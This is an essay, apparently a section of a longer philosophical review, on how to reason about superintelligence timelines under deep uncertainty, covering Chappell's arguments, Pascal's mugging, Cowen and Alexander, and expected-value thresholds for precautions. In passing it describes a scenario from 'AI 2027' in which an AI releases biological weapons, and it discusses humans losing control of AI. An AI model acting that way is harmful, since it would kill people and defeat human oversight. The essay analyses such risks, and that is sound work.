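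In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years into four: science hits a barrier, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that leave humanity alone, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. This scheme doesn't require a date for the arrival of powerful AI, but they also argue that there are good reasons to expect AI of roughly human-level intelligence soon, and that even this could be dangerous.

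Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write in *Artificial Intelligence* that people "may soon" share the world with highly capable AI. In a footnote on how soon, they cite the survey date of 2047 and a Metaculus date of 2032, then warn that such developments are hard even for experts to predict and that AI's record suggests it may be especially hard. They don't choose between the dates, which is reasonable in an overview of arguments about risk but leaves readers to decide for themselves what "soon" means.

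Chappell explains most fully why he withholds judgment. He told a critic that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment on whether it was useful, and elsewhere he has said that he is no expert on existential risk and that his probabilities for it are basically made up. He is unsure whether to rely on history, on specialists or on his own reading of the arguments, so he gives some credence to each. His claim that superintelligence has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years sets only a minimum. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept it, but someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could not.

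Chappell's and Lederman's modesty about their expertise is a good reason for them not to announce a date for superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that the date is unknowable or far off. Four examples are also too few to show how common this reticence is among philosophers.

### The case against abstaining

People who decline to give a forecast may still be acting on one. Suppose a professor says she has no view about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2031, then begins a ten-year project that superintelligence would make pointless and encourages her students to do the same. She seems to be treating an early arrival as unlikely, but she might give it a 40 percent chance and plan for a later arrival because her choices make more difference in that case. A colleague could fairly ask which it is, and she wouldn't be answering if she repeated that she has no view. Ord's list of mistakes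 includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

When experts withhold their forecasts, they also change the range of opinion the public hears. Suppose three of ten informed people put the chance of superintelligence by 2031 at 50 percent and the other seven put it at 10 percent. If everyone speaks, the average is 22 percent. If five of the more doubtful people decline to answer because the question is too uncertain, the average of the published forecasts rises to 34 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The published average could instead be too low if people who expected an early date kept quiet to avoid sounding foolish. In either case, company leaders with shares to sell will probably keep making predictions, and the public will have fewer other forecasts to compare them with.

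Goldman's ratio provides the best reply. A philosopher who reads METR's report, listens to Patel's interviews and then announces "30 percent" may add nothing to what METR and Patel's guests have already said. If newspapers count her as another expert, the agreement will look stronger than it is. She can contribute more by checking other people's reasoning and definitions, which she can do without giving a date herself.

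That is a good argument against presenting a borrowed number as an independent opinion, but a weak one against giving any number when asked. The outsider can say where her estimate comes from and how wide it is. For superintelligence by the end of 2031, a range from a few percent to a little over half seems defensible. The low end is close to the historical starting probabilities, and the high end is close to Kokotajlo's estimate. This range is too wide to settle the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but it excludes near-certainty that superintelligence will or won't arrive by then.

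## Taking the possibility seriously without a forecast

A probability somewhere between a few percent and a little over half may be enough to act on, even if it's too uncertain to predict when superintelligence will arrive. People insure their houses without knowing when, or whether, there will be a fire. Chappell, who gives no date, has made two arguments that people as unsure as he is should support research into AI's dangers and some precautions against them.

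### Chappell's two arguments

His more general argument covers global catastrophes of every kind, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In paraphrase:

1. There are several reasonable ways to estimate the risk of a catastrophe this century, such as looking at humanity's record of survival, deferring to specialists, or judging the arguments oneself.
2. Someone who doesn't know which way is best should divide her credence among them.
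3. Some of them give a disturbingly high risk.
4. So her overall estimate won't be negligible.
5. It is worth spending something to reduce a small chance of an enormous loss.
6. So she should support some research and precaution.

Chappell illustrates the fifth step with nuclear power. He trusts that any given reactor has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but if he lived near one he would still want it to have safety engineers.

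The fourth step follows from arithmetic. Suppose she gives 90 percent weight to an approach that puts the risk at 0.01 percent, and 10 percent weight to one that puts it at 10 percent. Her overall estimate, the weighted average, is about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the approach she thinks is probably wrong. To get below 0.1 percent, she would have to give the second approach less than 1 percent weight. Someone who thinks one of two approaches is right, but doesn't know which, should use the weighted average. The geometric mean of the odds, which would give only 0.02 percent, is a way of pooling people's forecasts.

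The argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* is about superintelligence in particular:

1. Nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and we shouldn't assume that politics will, so it is a matter of time. There is at least a 1 percent chance that it will arrive within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even without sudden jumps in AI's abilities, humans could gradually lose control of their future.
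4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment. A 1 percent chance, within a decade, of technology that we might not survive is such a risk.
5. So AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

Chappell wants philosophers who dismiss the risk to explain which step they reject. They might think the probability is negligible, or that people should ignore the risk even though its probability isn't negligible. He finds both positions unreasonable.

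The argument also needs an estimate of how likely superintelligence is to cause disaster, since it might turn out well. If there is a 1 percent chance that it arrives and a 10 percent chance that its arrival would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is one in a thousand. With roughly 8 billion people now alive, that is still an expected 8 million deaths, which is more than enough to justify a safety budget.

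### Is the number too high, and would the work help?

Chappell mostly asserts the 1 percent rather than deriving it, and the AI researcher who debated him thought it was far too high given base rates. But other methods give similar numbers. A reader who took Chappell's side supposed a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century, which is 2.5 percent per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five leaves 0.5 percent for the next decade, which he still thought worth worrying about. Davidson's method, with his best guess for the first-year chance, gives a 1.3 percent chance of AGI by 2031 without considering what AI can do. Superintelligence is harder than AGI, but the evidence from 2026 raises the estimate, so 1 percent looks cautious.

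Another reader guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was only one in ten million. He agreed that this called for some investigation and precautions, but didn't consider them urgent. That is consistent with his estimate, which amounts to an average of 800 deaths. But to keep that estimate while granting a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within the decade, he would have to believe that humanity had at least a 99.999 percent chance of surviving the decade if it arrived. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence.

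The AI researcher's other objection doesn't depend on the probability. He judges causes by whether they are important, neglected and tractable, and thinks AI safety fails the last two tests even if the probability is 1 percent. He argues that it isn't neglected, because companies, governments and universities already work on it, and that it isn't tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist.

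Chappell left this objection to others, but it has a partial answer. If superintelligence arrives within five years, it will probably come from systems much like today's, because there would be little time to replace them. Research on today's systems is therefore most likely to be useful in the case that worries Chappell, and the researcher can call it useless only because he assumes that case won't happen. Some of it may still be useless, since nobody has shown that methods for controlling current models will work on much more capable ones.

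Neglectedness is a good test for a donor choosing where the next dollar will do the most good. It doesn't show that a society should spend less than it does now on problems that aren't neglected, such as fire protection.

### Pascal's mugging

Some critics suspect that reasoning like Chappell's would justify almost anything. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to save an astronomical number of lives if you give him your wallet. You are nearly certain that he is lying, but he can keep raising the number until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* traces the name to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. It also notes that the problem, unlike Pascal's wager about God, involves no infinities, so the usual paradoxes of infinity can't explain it.

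The natural defence is that 1 percent is too large a probability to count as Pascalian. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, published on Thing of Things, describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and nobody said one in a sextillion and then appealed to the vast number of future people.

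Thornley (2026) argues that this defence uses the wrong probability. Someone deciding whether to act needs to consider the chance that *her action* will prevent the disaster, which can be tiny even when the disaster is likely. If an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, you still have no reason to throw stones at it. Thornley nevertheless thinks that the charge doesn't apply to AI safety, because a small number of company leaders and policymakers make the key decisions and other people have a realistic chance of influencing them.

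In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people working together could cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which gives them a one in a thousand chance of preventing it. Each person's average share of that chance is one in ten million, which is smaller than the risks Lewis has in mind. A government deciding whether to fund all 10,000 should use the one in a thousand figure. Which figure an individual should use is less clear, but most people don't think voting is irrational merely because one vote seldom decides an election. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* adds that people seem to call an argument a Pascal's wager mainly when its conclusion would require them to change their lives. Hardly anyone applies that label to the fear that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

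How well a probability is supported may matter more than its size. An airline's one-in-a-million figure comes from millions of flights, whereas Chappell concedes that his own figures for existential risk are basically made up. One of his critics asked whether he should also give Hinduism at least a 1 percent chance of being true, since it has 1.2 billion followers and would matter a great deal if it were. The reader who had defended Chappell answered that superintelligence, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known law of physics, and that some of the world's most advanced companies are trying to build it. That answer seems good enough. The 1 percent is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the comparison with the mugger to be fair.

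Chappell also rejects the extreme conclusion that makes the mugging absurd. He thinks devoting 99.9 percent of the world's resources to existential risk would be fanatical and devoting only 0.001 percent would be imprudent. Most of the disagreement is about what share between those two figures is right.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Deep uncertainty leads some people away from caution, including the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring, and he thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people who debate the subject for long become too pessimistic because destruction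 is easier to describe than the many adjustments a society makes to cope.

Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't choose to avoid change, since the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He therefore wants AI development to go ahead. He also supports work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

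Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People wouldn't find it reassuring that they had no idea what to expect.

Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and rejects three candidates:

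- *Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so this one probably won't.* That depends on the comparison. Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.
- *Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1 percent.* The outcomes aren't equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list by dividing the harmless ones more finely.
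- *Nobody has proved that AI will kill us, so we should treat the chance as zero.* Doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, Alexander says, when they took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a sign that it didn't happen.

Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety, but it doesn't justify any particular probability either, high or low. His claim that anyone with *total* uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent fails for the same reason as counting outcomes. Someone totally uncertain about dates would have to give 50 percent to superintelligence arriving by 2028 and 50 percent to its arriving by 2126. Together these imply that it has no chance of arriving in the 98 years between.

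Cowen is right about detailed stories. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with one ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI spreads a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray in mid-2030. Each added detail makes a story less likely, so this one is very unlikely. But "people lose control of AI" covers thousands of such stories, and their combined probability needn't be small.

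He is less agnostic than he sounds. In the same essay he predicts that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, and that governments will not cooperate to slow AI down. His case for going ahead relies on these forecasts, though he says nobody can foresee that kind of future. *0. Introduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him more charitably, as someone who doubts on historical grounds that anyone can forecast complex social change. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies to optimists too. His point that the world will change with or without AI is a fair reply to people who compare a future with AI to one of perfect calm, but it doesn't help anyone choose between building AI quickly and building it carefully.

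### Responsible scepticism

Williams is also a sceptic, but he thinks sceptics should worry more than Cowen does. In his view, "responsible" sceptics accept that AI is improving fast. They don't call current models fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy.

He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputes how well Pinker has done by that standard. Alexander says that in a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and the next model did. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. His criticism of Pinker's record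 is fair, but the lack of a reason to expect a ceiling at one particular level isn't a reason to expect that there is none nearby. Nor does it show how long AI will take to reach that level.

Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must allow that the people expecting superintelligence soon might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also concludes that even if the best of these arguments succeed, change would still go in the same direction, only with slower self-improvement, patchier and weaker superintelligence, and more gradual social change than proponents expect.

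Many far-fetched claims have no decisive argument against them, so the lack of one against imminent superintelligence proves little by itself. It matters here because the sceptical arguments still leave a probability of at least a few percent. Sceptics agree that AI will become much more capable but dispute how fast, and the most expensive decisions depend on the speed. A society heading toward much more capable AI over forty years has good reason to learn how to control it, but much less reason to halt development next year.

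Someone who rejects the idea that AI is heading toward superintelligence can still want precautions. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport is confident that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence but still warns that their attempts could do damage.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether a rough probability is good enough depends on the price of acting. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives during the period a measure covers, and *L* the average loss if it arrives and nobody has taken the measure. Let *e* be the share of that loss the measure would remove, and *c* its cost, which people pay whether or not superintelligence arrives. The expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*, so the measure is worthwhile when

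*p* > *c* / (*eL*).

Suppose *L* is 1,000, in any unit, and *e* is 0.1. The table applies the rule to probabilities from 2 to 50 percent.

| Cost | Worthwhile if the probability is above | Decision for a range of 2–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Adopt |
| 5 | 5% | Depends on the forecast |
| 20 | 20% | Depends on the forecast |
| 60 | 60% | Reject |

She can adopt the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without narrowing her range. She needs a better forecast to decide on the measure that costs 20. Averaging the ends of her range won't settle the question, because the simple average, 26 percent, is above the threshold and the geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to 12.5 percent, is below it.

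She can be wrong in either direction. If she adopts the measure that costs 20 and the right probability is 2 percent, she pays 20 for an expected benefit of 2, a loss of 18. If she refuses it and the right probability is 50 percent, she gives up an expected benefit of 50 to save 20, a loss of 30. With these numbers, refusing is the worse mistake. If the measure cost 40 instead, the losses would be 38 and 10, and adopting it would be the worse mistake.

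The rule also shows why tractability matters. If safety research would remove 1 percent of the loss instead of 10, the threshold for the cheapest measure rises from 1 to 10 percent, and her range is no longer enough to decide whether that measure is justified. Doubt that the research works is therefore a serious objection, even from a critic who accepts Chappell's probability.

Cheap measures can also add up to an expensive programme. Suppose 25 measures cost 1 each but overlap, so that all of them together would remove only 20 percent of the loss. Together they cost 25 and have a threshold of 12.5 percent, although each would have passed easily by itself. People who recommend a few simple precautions therefore have to check how much each new one adds to those already in place.

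### Which choices depend on the date

There are no agreed values of *e* and *L* for real precautions, but for many it is easy to judge how much the case for them depends on when superintelligence arrives. The date barely matters if a precaution costs little compared with the possible loss and stays useful even if superintelligence comes late.

| Choice | Main cost | If superintelligence is decades away |
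|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Researchers and computing power | Some of it still helps |
| Incident reporting | Companies' staff time | Regulators learn from ordinary failures |
| Access for evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | The public still gets better evidence |
| A long pause | Delayed benefits, enforcement and political support | Much of the cost buys little |
| Leaving a career for short-term AI work | The work given up | The longer career might have done more good |
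| A bet on fast AI progress by a fixed date | The stake | The bet may lose everything |

Giving evaluators access is a good example of a measure that takes little effort. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed several well-known forecasts but took only about half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic's staff time. Similar access at other companies could narrow the range of forecasts that makes decisions about more demanding measures so hard.

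Safety research can also remain useful for decades. Work that will still be useful in thirty years should be judged by the probability that superintelligence arrives within thirty years, not five, and nearly everyone thinks the thirty-year probability is higher. This advantage is smaller for research tied closely to today's models, which may be obsolete by then.

A pause is different because its timing matters. If governments halt development in 2027 and superintelligence turns out to have been 20 years away, people lose years of medical and economic benefits and may be unwilling to accept another halt when they need one. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, they may act too late. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but accepts that one could backfire, since chips might pile up while it lasted and leave many companies ready to race when it ended. Governments would give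 up much less by preparing for a pause, for example by working out how countries could check each other's datacentres. The case for such preparation barely depends on when superintelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the world needs a workable plan, although Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

The date also matters to investors. Cowen has challenged people worried about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They and the enthusiasts both expect AI to become far more powerful, which matters more to most investors than whether the chance of extinction is 5 or 85 percent. Some of them also recommend options that pay only if share prices rise a lot. Such options expire, so a buyer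 who is right about AI but three years early can lose the whole stake.

### Planning for more than one date

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses the same reasoning to warn against two responses to uncertainty that he finds common in government. Some officials choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider no eruption credible too. Other officials wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects it to last until superintelligence or something like it is almost here, when only crude responses will be left.

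Planning for the most likely period would be a mistake too. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI arriving at 28 percent in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next one, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent in later terms. By that forecast, a plan that assumed the next term would have about a 65 percent chance of being wrong. The terms also require different plans. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies might lead, China might make much better chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy.

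He wants governments to give early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that people already working on AI safety give it too much weight and neglect projects that take years to produce results. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

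The same calculation applies to careers. Suppose a five-year project is worth *V* times as much as the best project that produces results immediately, but is worth nothing if superintelligence arrives first, which has probability *p*. The five-year project is the better choice when *V* is greater than 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 1.25 if *p* is 20 percent and 2 if *p* is 50 percent. A student whose doctorate would make her three times as useful can therefore start it without a forecast, even if she thinks the probability could be anywhere from 2 to 50 percent. If it would make her only one and a half times as useful, she needs to know whether the probability is above or below a third.

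The rule leaves out one reason to work now, which Ord also raises. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will later, so each may achieve more. If that doubles the value of immediate work, the doctorate has to make the student up to four times as useful to justify the delay, and the student who would become three times as useful can't decide without a forecast. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

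Ord would rather have some people prepare for 2028 and others build institutions for the late 2030s than have everyone hedge in their own career, provided somebody covers each plausible period. Those who prepare for 2028 may have to explain in 2035 why nothing happened, and Ord worries that the public will then dismiss their warnings about later systems as well. The people planning for the 2030s risk opening their institutions too late.
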